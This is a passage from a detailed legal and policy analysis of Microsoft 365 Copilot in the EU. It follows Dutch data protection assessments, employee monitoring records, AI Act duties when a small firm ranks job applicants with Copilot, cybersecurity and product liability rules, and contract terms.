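Complying with data protection law can take considerable work. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (Økonomistyrelsen og Statens It, 2026), a Danish state agency's assessment of Copilot, runs to 245 pages and names the agency as the controller. The Dutch government told parliament, in a letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, that schools and universities were responsible for complying with the GDPR but found this increasingly difficult. The government therefore decided to support central assessments of widely used products.

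SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, carries out such assessments for more than 120 members. Its vendor compliance team started in January 2024 with ten employees. *Balancing big tech demands, community & values* (Meulenkamp and Kappetijn, 2025), a set of slides about the work, compares that number with Microsoft's 221,000. SURF worked on Copilot with SLM Rijk, the team that manages the Dutch government's dealings with Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon, and hired the consultancy Privacy Company to help.

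SURF published its first assessment in December 2024. According to the Dutch IT news site Computable, the 213-page document found four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones. PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) reports that SURF advised its members not to use the paid version of Copilot for the time being.

SLM Rijk, which buys for the Dutch government, reached the same conclusion. Its *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) traces the high risks mainly to Microsoft's lack of openness about how it processes personal data. As a result, people couldn't properly exercise their right to see their data, and organizations couldn't ensure that data about people was accurate. Organizations also knew too little about the data that Microsoft said it needed to run Copilot. SLM Rijk had suggested remedies, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments.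 The memo let small pilots continue if they were well supervised and did not aim to process personal data. Fifty employees at Eindhoven University of Technology had been taking part in one such pilot since May 2024, according to Cursor's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s Copilot*.

SLM Rijk also tried to assess Copilot's effects on fundamental rights other than privacy, but stopped because the Dutch government's method for doing so didn't suit a general-purpose assistant. An assessor can examine an algorithm that selects benefit claims for fraud checks by looking at that one decision, but staff may use Copilot for tasks as different as summarizing a meeting and drafting a dismissal letter.

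### What the negotiations changed

Talks began in January 2025, and Microsoft accepted a target date of April 4. De Ranitz, then Microsoft's Dutch public sector lead, wrote in *Microsoft Update* that the company had dealt with all four concerns before that date: how long it keeps diagnostic data, what it provides when people ask for their data, how clearly it describes the data it collects, and how accurate Copilot's answers are. She described responsibility for accuracy as shared, because organizations have to teach their staff that Copilot predicts text and should not make decisions for them.

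SURF agreed only in part. In September 2025 it published a revised assessment with two medium risks and nine low ones. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists the medium risks as inaccurate or incomplete personal data in answers, and Microsoft's 18-month retention of pseudonymised diagnostic data about users. SURF no longer advised against Copilot but recommended restraint. It told institutions to block access to Bing, write clear rules on AI and decide for each kind of work whether staff may use Copilot.

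Privacy Company notes that the nine low risks are low only if the institution takes the recommended measures, so a university that buys the licenses and ignores those measures can't rely on SURF's result. Microsoft's changes reduced its own part of the risk, but customers have to handle much of what remains.

The assessors read Microsoft's documents and tested the product. According to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*, they intercepted Copilot's network traffic on Windows, on Macs and in browsers, and found 208 types of telemetry events, the small reports that software sends to its maker about how people use it. When they asked Copilot about international data transfers, it suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but gave the same source for each, one of ten articles stored in the test organization's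 SharePoint.

On May 27, 2026, Microsoft reported that a further reassessment had left the advice from SURF and SLM Rijk unchanged and that the same two medium risks remained. The report is titled *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), but the two risks that were still open in September 2025 were still open eight months later. Microsoft maintains that Copilot complies with the GDPR on both points. It could presumably resolve the dispute over the retention period by shortening it.

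### What a small employer can use

Suppose the building firm is in Rotterdam and wants Copilot licenses for its thirty employees. The bookkeeper can start from Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), a template for public bodies that broadly follows a sample from the Irish regulator. Microsoft also offers a version for businesses. The template saves him a lot of writing, but Microsoft wrote the description of the product he is assessing. He can't intercept the telemetry to check that description, and Microsoft is unlikely to discuss its planned changes with him.

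SURF could do both. Microsoft told it about improvements it had not yet released, some of them confidential, and SURF could make its advice to a whole sector depend on Microsoft's answers. The firm still benefits, because Microsoft says it made the changes for all its commercial customers and SURF always publishes its assessments. The bookkeeper could usefully work through SURF's list of precautions.

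However, he can't rely on SURF's conclusion alone. The assessment covers paid education licenses, not the Copilot Chat that his staff may already have without a paid license, and universities don't hold the same data as builders. SURF also states in its principles that a DPIA is advice and that institutions "remain ultimately responsible". If a customer complains about Copilot, citing a Dutch university cooperative's assessment won't be an adequate answer.

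### Records of what staff ask

The clerk uses other people's data, but the assistant also collects data about her. Her requests may reveal more about her than her finished work does. She might ask Copilot to explain a term her manager assumes she knows, or to help her write to the personnel department about an illness.

Copilot saves an employee's prompts and its own answers. Early in 2025, the Dutch municipalities' information security service (IBD) warned that it was unclear how long Microsoft kept them, and told municipalities to limit unnecessary storage (*Notitie DPIA MS Copilot*, 2025). An employer can retrieve this material from the employee's mailbox, as the hospital's search for labeled emails showed. The table shows the main records of an employee's use of Copilot.

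| Record | What it shows about the clerk | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Her questions and Copilot's replies | The clerk, and anyone the firm allows to search mailboxes for investigations or legal cases |
| Audit log | When she used Copilot and which emails and files it opened, but not the conversation | Administrators with access to the log |
| Usage report | When she last used Copilot in each app | Administrators; names are hidden unless the firm chooses to show them |
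| Copilot Dashboard | How much groups of employees use Copilot, not what anyone wrote | Managers and others to whom the firm gives access |
| Diagnostic data | Technical events under a pseudonym, for up to 18 months | Microsoft, which can supply it to the firm if the clerk asks for her data |

Managers are most likely to see the dashboard, which is the least revealing record. The other records are more sensitive because each concerns one person. The Commission told staff in its privacy statement, quoted in the EDPS decision, that event data would "allow to monitor all activity in the cloud environment of each user". The EDPS wrote that the logs could track individual users in extreme detail. Both statements were about Microsoft 365 in general, and Copilot adds the employee's own questions to the records.

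In a firm of thirty people, the bookkeeper may be both the administrator and the clerk's manager. Hiding employees' names protects the clerk only until the bookkeeper changes the setting. The firm could require the owner to approve any search of an employee's prompts and record the reason. This costs nothing and would make casual reading of prompts much harder to excuse.

### What the employer has to tell staff

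The GDPR requires employers to tell staff what data they collect about them, why, how long they keep it and who receives it. A notice that says only "We use Microsoft 365" is not enough if the firm can search staff prompts. A useful notice would tell staff that Copilot saves their conversations, who may open them and in what circumstances. Staff should receive it before they start using the assistant, which is difficult if the assistant is added by default.

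The employer also has to keep to its stated purposes. If the firm searches the audit log after a flaw like SearchLeak to find out whether an attacker reached its email, its purpose is security. If the bookkeeper notices during the search that the clerk hardly uses Copilot and mentions it in her appraisal, he is using the data for a different purpose, and the firm would need to show that this purpose is compatible with the original one or has its own legal basis. The clerk's consent would seldom solve this, because an employee can't easily refuse her employer.

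Many employers also have to involve a works council, the body that employees elect to represent them. In Germany, the works council has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, so the employer needs its agreement or a decision from an arbitration board. Dutch works councils have a similar right of consent. With a bundled assistant, an employer might need agreement for a feature that the platform has already turned on.

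The Hamburg Labor Court ruled on a related dispute in January 2024. A manufacturer had issued guidelines and allowed employees to use ChatGPT at work through the browser, with their own accounts. The group works council asked the court to stop this until the two sides had reached an agreement. The court refused, partly because the employer couldn't see when or how anyone used ChatGPT and so couldn't use it to monitor staff, even if OpenAI recorded their use.

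On that reasoning, a works council has a much stronger case over Copilot in a company account, where the employer controls the mailbox and the logs. A work account protects customers' data better than an employee's personal ChatGPT account, but it also gives the employer a record of what the employee asked. An agreement with the works council could allow the employer to search those records for security incidents and legal claims, but not for appraisals. The EU's AI Act adds duties toward workers for some systems.

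### A manager asks about an employee

Copilot can also produce statements about staff. A manager might ask which member of the team has been difficult lately, and Copilot could base an answer on months of emails. Microsoft has introduced a Workplace Harms filter to help stop the models from using workplace communications to evaluate employees or draw conclusions about them. Kimmijser writes that Microsoft developed the filter in dialogue with works councils around the world.

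The filter gives employees a protection that their own employer could not have provided, because the employer can't edit the system prompt. It also stops an employer from asking questions it shouldn't. But in September 2025 the assessors complained that Microsoft had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose, and that customers could neither turn it off nor adjust it. Employees may be glad that their manager can't turn it off, but they have more reason to object to the thin documentation, because neither they nor the works council can tell which questions the filter should catch.

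Filters can also distort answers by leaving things out. If a personnel officer asks for a summary of a harassment complaint and the filter removes the accusation, the summary might make the complaint look trivial. This is presumably one reason SURF asked institutions for copies of complaints about incorrect filtering as well as inaccurate personal data.

Suppose Copilot tells a manager that the clerk received a formal warning last year, when the warning went to a colleague. The GDPR gives her the right to have inaccurate data about her corrected, and she would ask her employer to do this. The firm should first find the source of the mistake. If it was a badly named file, the firm can correct it. The firm should also correct or delete the saved answer, look for any documents the manager copied it into, and tell the people who received them.

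Copilot may have produced the statement without any wrong source, as with the five scientific papers. In that case, the firm can correct only the answer itself. It can report the error to Microsoft, but it can't stop Copilot from giving another manager the same wrong answer later. The clerk may not find out, because she can't see what others ask about her.

Microsoft's view that users should check the answers is reasonable for a draft letter, where the author knows what she meant to say. It works less well here because the clerk, who could spot the mistake at once, isn't part of the conversation. The firm can reduce the risk by forbidding managers to use Copilot's answers in personnel decisions unless they have opened the original document. In September 2025, Microsoft was also planning to add "friction" to the interface so that users would be more likely to check what they read.

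If she also wants to know what data exists about her, she again asks the firm, which can search its own tenant but needs Microsoft's help with the diagnostic data. Microsoft told the EDPS that it reconnects pseudonymous records to the person when a customer instructs it to answer such a request. Before the 2025 changes, its replies contained empty fields without explanation, and an employer that passed them on had to answer for gaps it couldn't interpret. According to PPC Land, Microsoft has since explained that it does not collect data for those fields.

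### When the platform becomes a controller

Microsoft is the employer's processor only while it handles the data for the employer and on the employer's instructions. Under the GDPR, and the equivalent rule that the EDPS applied, a processor that breaks the law by deciding the purposes and means of processing itself counts as a controller for that processing. It then needs its own legal basis and answers for the processing directly. This applies even if the contract names Microsoft as a processor.

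The Commission's contract shows how hard the line can be to draw. It allowed Microsoft to process data both to provide the services and for its own "business operations", which included billing, calculating staff compensation, and internal and financial reporting. Microsoft argued that it used only statistics for these purposes, such as how many people at the Commission had used Teams in a month. Before counting, it replaced names with codes, so a log might record that Teams had crashed five times in a day for "User 12345678".

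The EDPS didn't accept that this took the logs outside data protection law. Microsoft kept the tables that link codes to people and sometimes used them, for instance to investigate a security incident or help a user with a problem. The logs it used to make the statistics were therefore still personal data, even if a finished total identified nobody. This meant that making the statistics was a use of personal data, and somebody had to be responsible for it.

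All the infringements listed at the front of the decision are the Commission's, including its failure to ensure that Microsoft processed data only on instructions. None is a finding that Microsoft was a controller. So a customer that signs a contract leaving the supplier's purposes vague can end up answering for them. A platform that wants customers to trust it as a processor could avoid the problem by using less of their data for itself.

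Copilot's web search is a clearer case because Microsoft says it is an independent controller for the queries that go to Bing. The employer still answers for letting staff send them, and Microsoft answers for what it does with them afterwards. SURF's advice to block Bing removes this second controller, but Copilot then has no current information from the web. That loss seems small for a university that handles research data about patients. The building firm might prefer to keep web search and forbid staff to put customers' names in their prompts.

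A platform that used its customers' prompts to train a model that it sells to everyone would also clearly be pursuing a purpose of its own, and it would need a legal basis. Microsoft avoids this as long as it keeps its promise not to train its foundation models on business customers' data.

### If control were joint

Two parties can also be joint controllers if they decide together why and how to process personal data. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a German education company that had a Facebook page. Facebook had designed the service and collected the visitors' data, but the company had chosen to run the page and set criteria for the visitor statistics it received. The Court held the company jointly responsible, even though those statistics were anonymous, and added that joint responsibility need not be equal.

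An employer that receives a dashboard from Microsoft is in a different position as long as Microsoft produces the figures only on the employer's behalf. Their positions would be more similar if Microsoft and the employer used the same records for agreed purposes, for instance if a platform and a large employer studied staff use of the assistant to improve the product and the employer's productivity.

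They would then have to agree openly on who does what, and make the main points of the agreement available to staff. It would be sensible to divide the duties according to what each can do. The employer would tell staff about the study, decide which managers may see the results and deal with wrong statements in its own files. The platform would explain what its software records, secure its servers and delete the data on time. They would also have to agree on who reports a breach.

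The clerk would not have to work out which of them was at fault. She could send a request for her data to either, and if unlawful processing harmed her, she could normally claim full compensation from any controller responsible for any part of the harm. That controller could then recover the other's share. This is a better position than she has today, when she would probably complain to her employer, which would have to write to Microsoft.

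## The EU's AI, cybersecurity and product liability laws applied to one assistant

Data protection law gives most duties to the organization using the assistant, because that organization decides what to do with people's data. Three newer EU laws treat the assistant as a product and put more of the burden on its maker. Under one of them, the AI Act, the organization can take on the maker's duties if it uses the assistant for a new purpose.

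Suppose the building firm in Rotterdam advertises for a site manager and receives eighty applications. The clerk saves them in a folder and asks Copilot to rank the candidates and name the best five. The owner interviews those five and hires one. The firm saves so much time that it does the same for its next two vacancies. Nobody decided to buy hiring software or asked whether an assistant for emails and documents was suitable for choosing people.

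### Why ranking applicants is high-risk

Microsoft remains the provider of Copilot, and the firm remains its deployer. The clerk ranks applicants for her employer, so the firm can't pass its duties on to her.

The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, policing and employment. The employment entry covers systems intended for recruitment, such as those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's guidance page *Employment* says such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, and lists automated ranking tools as an example. A model trained on decades of text in which site managers were men could mark down a woman, and the owner would see only the resulting list. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* adds that the rules extend to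 freelancers, so choosing among self-employed plasterers would probably count.

Making the final decision himself doesn't help the owner much. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement has no effect on whether a use is on the list. That involvement can help to show that one of four exceptions applies, for example because the system does only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. But no exception is available if the system profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating how well they would do a job.

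The European Commission also discusses a system that recommends jobseekers to employers. The exceptions don't cover it, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers hear about. Copilot's ranking had the same effect on the 75 applicants the owner never met. An exception would be more likely to apply if the firm only asked Copilot to put the applications into a common format.

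### What Microsoft intended

Whether Copilot itself is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines that purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Microsoft could say that it built Copilot for general office work and never meant it to choose employees.

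The European Commission proposes that the intended purpose of such a general system includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this "may set a high bar", since many providers market general AI products for recruitment and other personnel work.

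The test would stop a platform from selling an assistant to personnel departments while disclaiming responsibility for what they do with it. It could also make nearly every general assistant high-risk, including for customers who only want help with email. Platforms would then have a strong incentive to rule out use in recruitment in every document they publish, and a customer who used the assistant to rank applicants anyway would be worse off.

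A technical block would be better evidence of an exclusion than a contract term. Microsoft's Workplace Harms filter may not amount to such a block, because it concerns workplace communications and a CV from a stranger isn't that kind of message.

The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft in May 2026, and they aren't binding even in final form. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

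### When the customer becomes the provider

If Microsoft has clearly excluded recruitment, Copilot is not a high-risk system when it reaches the firm. Article 25 of the Act then becomes important. It turns a deployer into a provider in three situations:

- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

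The third situation could cover the building firm, but using Copilot to rank applicants may not change the product's intended purpose. The clerk hasn't altered anything Microsoft wrote about it. The Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behavior. Asking an office assistant to rank CVs fits that description well. If every such request made the customer a provider, there would be little need for the term.

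On the other hand, Article 25 lists a change of purpose separately from a substantial modification, which suggests that a customer can become a provider without modifying the software. People usually give a general-purpose system a new purpose by using it for something new. If such use never counted as a change of purpose, a company could run all its hiring through an assistant whose maker had excluded recruitment, and nobody would have a provider's duties.

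The most sensible dividing line between misuse and a new purpose is a decision by the organization. One request from a clerk, which her employer neither knew about nor wanted, looks like misuse. If the bookkeeper builds an agent called "Applicant ranking", gives it selection criteria and tells staff to use it for every vacancy, the firm has given the system a new purpose. The three vacancies fall between these cases. The owner knew about the rankings and relied on them, so by the third vacancy he would struggle to call them an accident. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should include examples.

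A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of the data used to develop and test it, and document how it works. The provider must also make sure that people can oversee the system and that it is accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Before release, the provider must assess the system against these requirements and register it in an EU database. Providers of recruitment systems can do this assessment themselves, without an outside body. After release, the provider must monitor the system in use and report serious incidents.

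Microsoft could do all this, but the building firm could not, because it can't inspect the system or stop Microsoft from changing it after the firm has tested it. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a small firm the limit is the lower of the two, which would be much less than €15 million for a firm with thirty employees, but still painful.

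### Help that the platform can refuse

The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) specify how the original provider must help a customer who has taken over its role. The provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The amendments also allow fines for providers that refuse.

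However, the original provider owes none of this if it "has clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The firm is therefore worst off when Microsoft's exclusion is clearest, because it may have become the provider but has no right under this rule to the information a provider needs. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs. The firm could try to rely on that, but Microsoft would answer that it never agreed to supply a hiring system.

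In practice, the firm would have to stop ranking applicants with Copilot. That is reasonable if the firm knew about the exclusion, but less so if the exclusion was in a document that nobody at a small builder would read. Microsoft could solve this by showing a warning when someone asks Copilot to rank a folder of CVs.

### The firm's duties as a deployer

If Copilot's intended purpose includes recruitment, Microsoft remains the provider and the firm has the lighter duties in Article 26. The firm must follow Microsoft's instructions for using Copilot and ensure that any data it controls is relevant to the task. It must also have someone with the necessary training and authority oversee the system. An owner who reads only the top five applications isn't overseeing the rejection of the other 75. He could read ten of those each time, before looking at their rank, and check whether he agrees with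 Copilot.

The firm must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. Six months is always at least 181 days, so Copilot's standard 180-day audit log falls just short, and the firm would have to export the records or pay for longer retention. The log leaves out the conversation, so the firm should also keep the clerk's prompt and the answer.

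Before an employer uses a high-risk system at work, it must inform the workers the system will affect and their representatives. Outside applicants aren't workers yet, but a separate rule requires deployers to tell people if such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. The firm could tell applicants in the job advertisement.

A rejected applicant may also be entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for it. The owner can explain that he interviewed only the five people Copilot ranked highest, but not why Copilot ranked someone sixth. If he asked Copilot, it would generate a plausible reason after the fact, which might not be the actual reason for the ranking. To meet this duty, the firm depends heavily on information from Microsoft.

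If the firm has reason to think the rankings put people's rights at risk, it must stop using them and inform Microsoft and the authorities. A public hospital that ranked nurses this way would also have to register its use of the system and assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. The amendments let the hospital refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the same content.

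### When the high-risk rules start

The high-risk rules for recruitment were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amendments moved them to December 2, 2027. The change of roles in Article 25 starts on the same day. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) names the lack of technical standards as one cause of the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

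The rules may apply to Copilot later than the new date, because under the amended Act a high-risk system already on the market by then stays outside them until its design changes significantly. This exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so the firm's duties could begin on the day Microsoft redesigns Copilot, which the firm doesn't choose and may not notice. Microsoft changes Copilot so often that the delay may not be long. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If the firm became a provider in 2028 by giving Copilot a new purpose, it could hardly claim that its hiring system had been on the market since before 2027.

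In the meantime, the firm must still make sure the rankings comply with the GDPR and the laws against discrimination in hiring.

### AI Act duties that already apply

From February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the ability to use AI sensibly. Since July 27, 2026, they only have to take measures to support its development, and the European Parliament and Council added that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The measures should suit the work. For the clerk, half an hour on why Copilot shouldn't rank applicants would be more useful than a general course on how language models work.

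Most of the AI Act's transparency rules began to apply on August 2, 2026, the same day authorities started to enforce the Act (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, providers must let people know that they are dealing with an AI system and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add the marks. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. The European Commission approved guidelines on these rules in July (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

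The building firm has little to do here, because a ranking used only inside the firm is neither a deepfake nor a publication. A town council that publishes news written by Copilot has to disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Since August 2025, companies that develop general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. They must also give information to companies that build the models into their own systems. OpenAI must therefore tell Microsoft what its model can and can't do, but the firm using the assistant has no right to see that information.

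The choice of platform also affects who supervises it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. That would normally include Gemini in Google Workspace. National authorities normally supervise Copilot when it runs on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The building firm answers to the Dutch authorities either way. If those authorities suspect that Google has broken the Act, they can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will take action.

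### Secure defaults under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products "with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It also covers processing on remote servers if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without that processing and the manufacturer designed the software that does it or is responsible for that software.

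Outlook on the clerk's laptop is such a product. Its Copilot button doesn't work without Microsoft's servers, so there is a good argument that those servers are part of the product too. If she opens Copilot only on a website, it is probably a cloud service, which falls under different security rules. The Act could therefore cover Copilot in Outlook but not on the website, although the browser itself is a product. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced practical guidance for manufacturers and other businesses.

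From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must deliver products with a secure default configuration and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must provide security updates. The requirement for secure defaults would make some of Microsoft's present choices harder to defend, though it doesn't mean that an assistant has to be off by default. Microsoft would have to explain, for example, why the tag for outside senders is off by default. Products already on the market are exempt from these requirements until the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

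The reporting duty started earlier, on September 11, 2026, and covers older products too. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform the affected users. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines.

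This duty would not have helped customers with most of the flaws that researchers have found in Copilot. All three ReLeak flaws were still open when the duty began, but a flaw is reportable only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it, and nobody had such evidence. The fault that bypassed confidentiality labels might have been reportable as a severe incident, which can include one that weakens a product's ability to protect sensitive data, but it happened before the duty began. From December 2027, manufacturers must also publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, but this will come too late for customers who would have turned the assistant off before the fix.

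The Cyber Resilience Act places no duties on a firm that only uses the software, but the GDPR requires the firm to protect the personal data it handles. The EU's NIS2 Directive also requires hospitals, energy companies and other larger organizations in important sectors to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to report significant incidents.

### Compensation for defective software

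The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and each EU country has to write it into its own law. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. The directive now explicitly counts software as a product, even if people only use it over the internet, so it doesn't matter here what is installed on the clerk's laptop.

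Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually defend itself by showing that the defect didn't exist when it released the product. That makes little sense for an assistant that changes every month. Under the new rules, the manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise later from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply a necessary security update. If Microsoft changes a model and an agent in Windows then deletes the family photos on someone's home computer, Microsoft can't defend itself by showing that last year's version was safe. A substantial update can also bring an older product under the new rules.

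An injured person can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The building firm cannot demand as much from Microsoft in an ordinary dispute about a bad answer.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, however, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage or data loss. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. If Copilot ranks a poor candidate first and the firm hires him and loses a contract because of him, the firm cannot claim under the Directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. It would have to claim under its contract with Microsoft, which limits what it can recover.

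The applicant whom Copilot wrongly ranked sixth can't use the Directive either, since discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count as damage on their own. She can sue the firm for discrimination, and under the GDPR if it misused her data. The EU's new rules for defective software therefore leave the employer as the obvious party to sue for the harm that makes recruitment high-risk.

### Workday and Air Canada

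The United States has no general counterpart to the AI Act, so questions like these usually reach a court after someone complains. The best-known case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He got none of the jobs and sued Workday rather than the employers.

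In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case against Workday continue on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The employers had allegedly handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, rejecting and recommending candidates, and she saw no reason to treat that differently because software did it. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025, she allowed the age discrimination claims to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged forty and over. Both rulings are preliminary and don't establish that the software discriminated against anyone, which Workday denies.

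The reasoning applies only partly to a bundled assistant. Workday sells software for hiring, and its customers allegedly let it reject people. Microsoft could say that it sold an office suite and that the firm alone decided to use it for recruitment. But the judge also stressed that Workday's tools allegedly did more than mechanically apply the employers' criteria. When the clerk asks Copilot for "the best five", it has to supply some criteria of its own, unlike a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience. A plaintiff could use that to argue that Microsoft is liable, especially if it had advertised Copilot for recruitment. An American employer would remain liable in any case, since the main federal laws against discrimination in hiring cover a firm of thirty people.

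Lawyers outside Canada often cite the Canadian decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, though it doesn't bind other courts. In 2022, a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

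Staff, rather than customers, normally use a bundled assistant. If Copilot drafts an email promising a ten-year roof guarantee and a clerk sends it, the firm has an even weaker excuse than Air Canada had, because its own employee made the promise. Moffatt v. Air Canada is less useful to a firm that wants to recover its money from the chatbot's supplier. Moffatt sued only the airline, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether the supplier should bear any of the cost.

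The table lists the main duties under the three EU laws and what the building firm would need from Microsoft, either to meet its own duties or to benefit from Microsoft's.

| Duty | Holder | Start date | What the organization needs from the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | Provider and deployer | February 2, 2025; present wording since July 27, 2026 | A plain account of what the assistant does badly |
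| Document general-purpose models and inform companies that build on them | Model developer | August 2, 2025 | The name of the model in use, and notice when it changes |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI; mark AI-generated content | Provider | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for marks in older systems | Marks that work without any action by staff |
| Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written public texts | Deployer | August 2, 2026 | A way to recognize AI-generated content |
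| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Manufacturer | September 11, 2026 | A notice that identifies the accounts and dates affected |
| Compensate people harmed by defective software | Manufacturer | Products marketed from December 9, 2026 | Records of updates, in case an injured person also sues the organization |
| Assess, document and monitor a high-risk system | Provider, or a deployer that has changed the system's purpose | December 2, 2027; later for older systems without significant design changes | A clear statement of whether recruitment is an intended use; if the organization is the provider, documentation, known failures and access for testing |
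| Oversee a high-risk system, keep its logs, and inform workers and applicants | Deployer | Same as above | Instructions for use, logs that last at least six months, and enough information to explain a ranking |
| Deliver secure default settings and security updates | Manufacturer | December 11, 2027; later for older products without substantial modifications | A list of protections that are off by default |

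## Contracts and competition law: what customers can bargain for

None of the three new EU laws lets the building firm recover its own financial losses if Copilot leaks its customers' bank details. What it can recover depends mainly on its contract with Microsoft, a standard document that the bookkeeper had to accept unchanged when he signed up.

### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft publishes a model of how it shares responsibility for AI with its customers. The model is based on cloud computing, where the provider typically secures the data center and the customer decides who may open the files. Microsoft's *AI architecture layers* divides an AI system into a platform layer, an application layer and a usage layer.

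The platform layer includes the infrastructure that runs the model, the training data and the configurations that change the model's behavior. The application layer is the software built around the model, including plugins that connect it to other programs. The usage layer covers what people do with the result. Its tasks include training users, managing their access, and securing and governing data.

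The customer's share of these tasks depends on what it has bought. A company that builds its own model on Microsoft's servers has to secure the model and its data. A company that builds an application on a Microsoft-run model service is responsible for the application and its use. Copilot is a finished service, so it leaves the customer the least to do, but Microsoft still expects the customer to manage how staff use it and to secure "any data provided or generated".

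It makes sense to leave the usage layer to the customer because an assistant adapts to whatever the user seems to want, while older programs required people to learn a fixed set of commands. Microsoft can't foresee that the clerk will ask Copilot to rank job applicants, but her employer can tell her not to.

Responsibility for data is harder to assign to one layer. The hospital had labelled its data as it was supposed to, but Copilot ignored the labels. In EchoLeak, the stolen data would have left through Microsoft's own Teams service. If customers had to secure their data against every danger, they would be responsible for flaws in software they can't inspect.

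### What the contract promises

The three layers assign tasks but set no consequences for doing them badly. Business software contracts usually set those consequences in several separate terms, most of which cover less than a customer might expect.

The data protection terms are the most useful to a European customer because the GDPR prescribes much of their content, including the processor's duty to follow the customer's documented instructions. A small customer using a bundled assistant gives most of its instructions through the admin controls, so it can't instruct the platform to do anything that has no setting.

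A service commitment typically promises that a service will be available for a certain share of each month and gives the customer a credit if it is not. That would not have helped the hospital, because Copilot remained available throughout the label fault but read more than it should have.

Under a copyright indemnity, the platform agrees to defend a customer against a claim that the assistant's output copied someone's work, and to pay if the claim succeeds. This could matter to the building firm if the clerk used an AI-generated picture in a brochure. It does not help a customer whose address leaked. Before relying on the indemnity, the bookkeeper should check whether it covers the version of the assistant his staff actually use, and whether the firm loses that protection by switching off a filter.

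Some of Microsoft's and Google's promises cover only particular products, although staff may see only one assistant. Microsoft's promise about European data does not extend to Bing, for example, and Google's certifications for the Gemini app did not cover Gemini in Chrome when Google announced that feature to administrators. A customer comparing the two companies should therefore ask which services each promise covers and what happens when the assistant uses one that isn't covered.

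### A cap of $5,040

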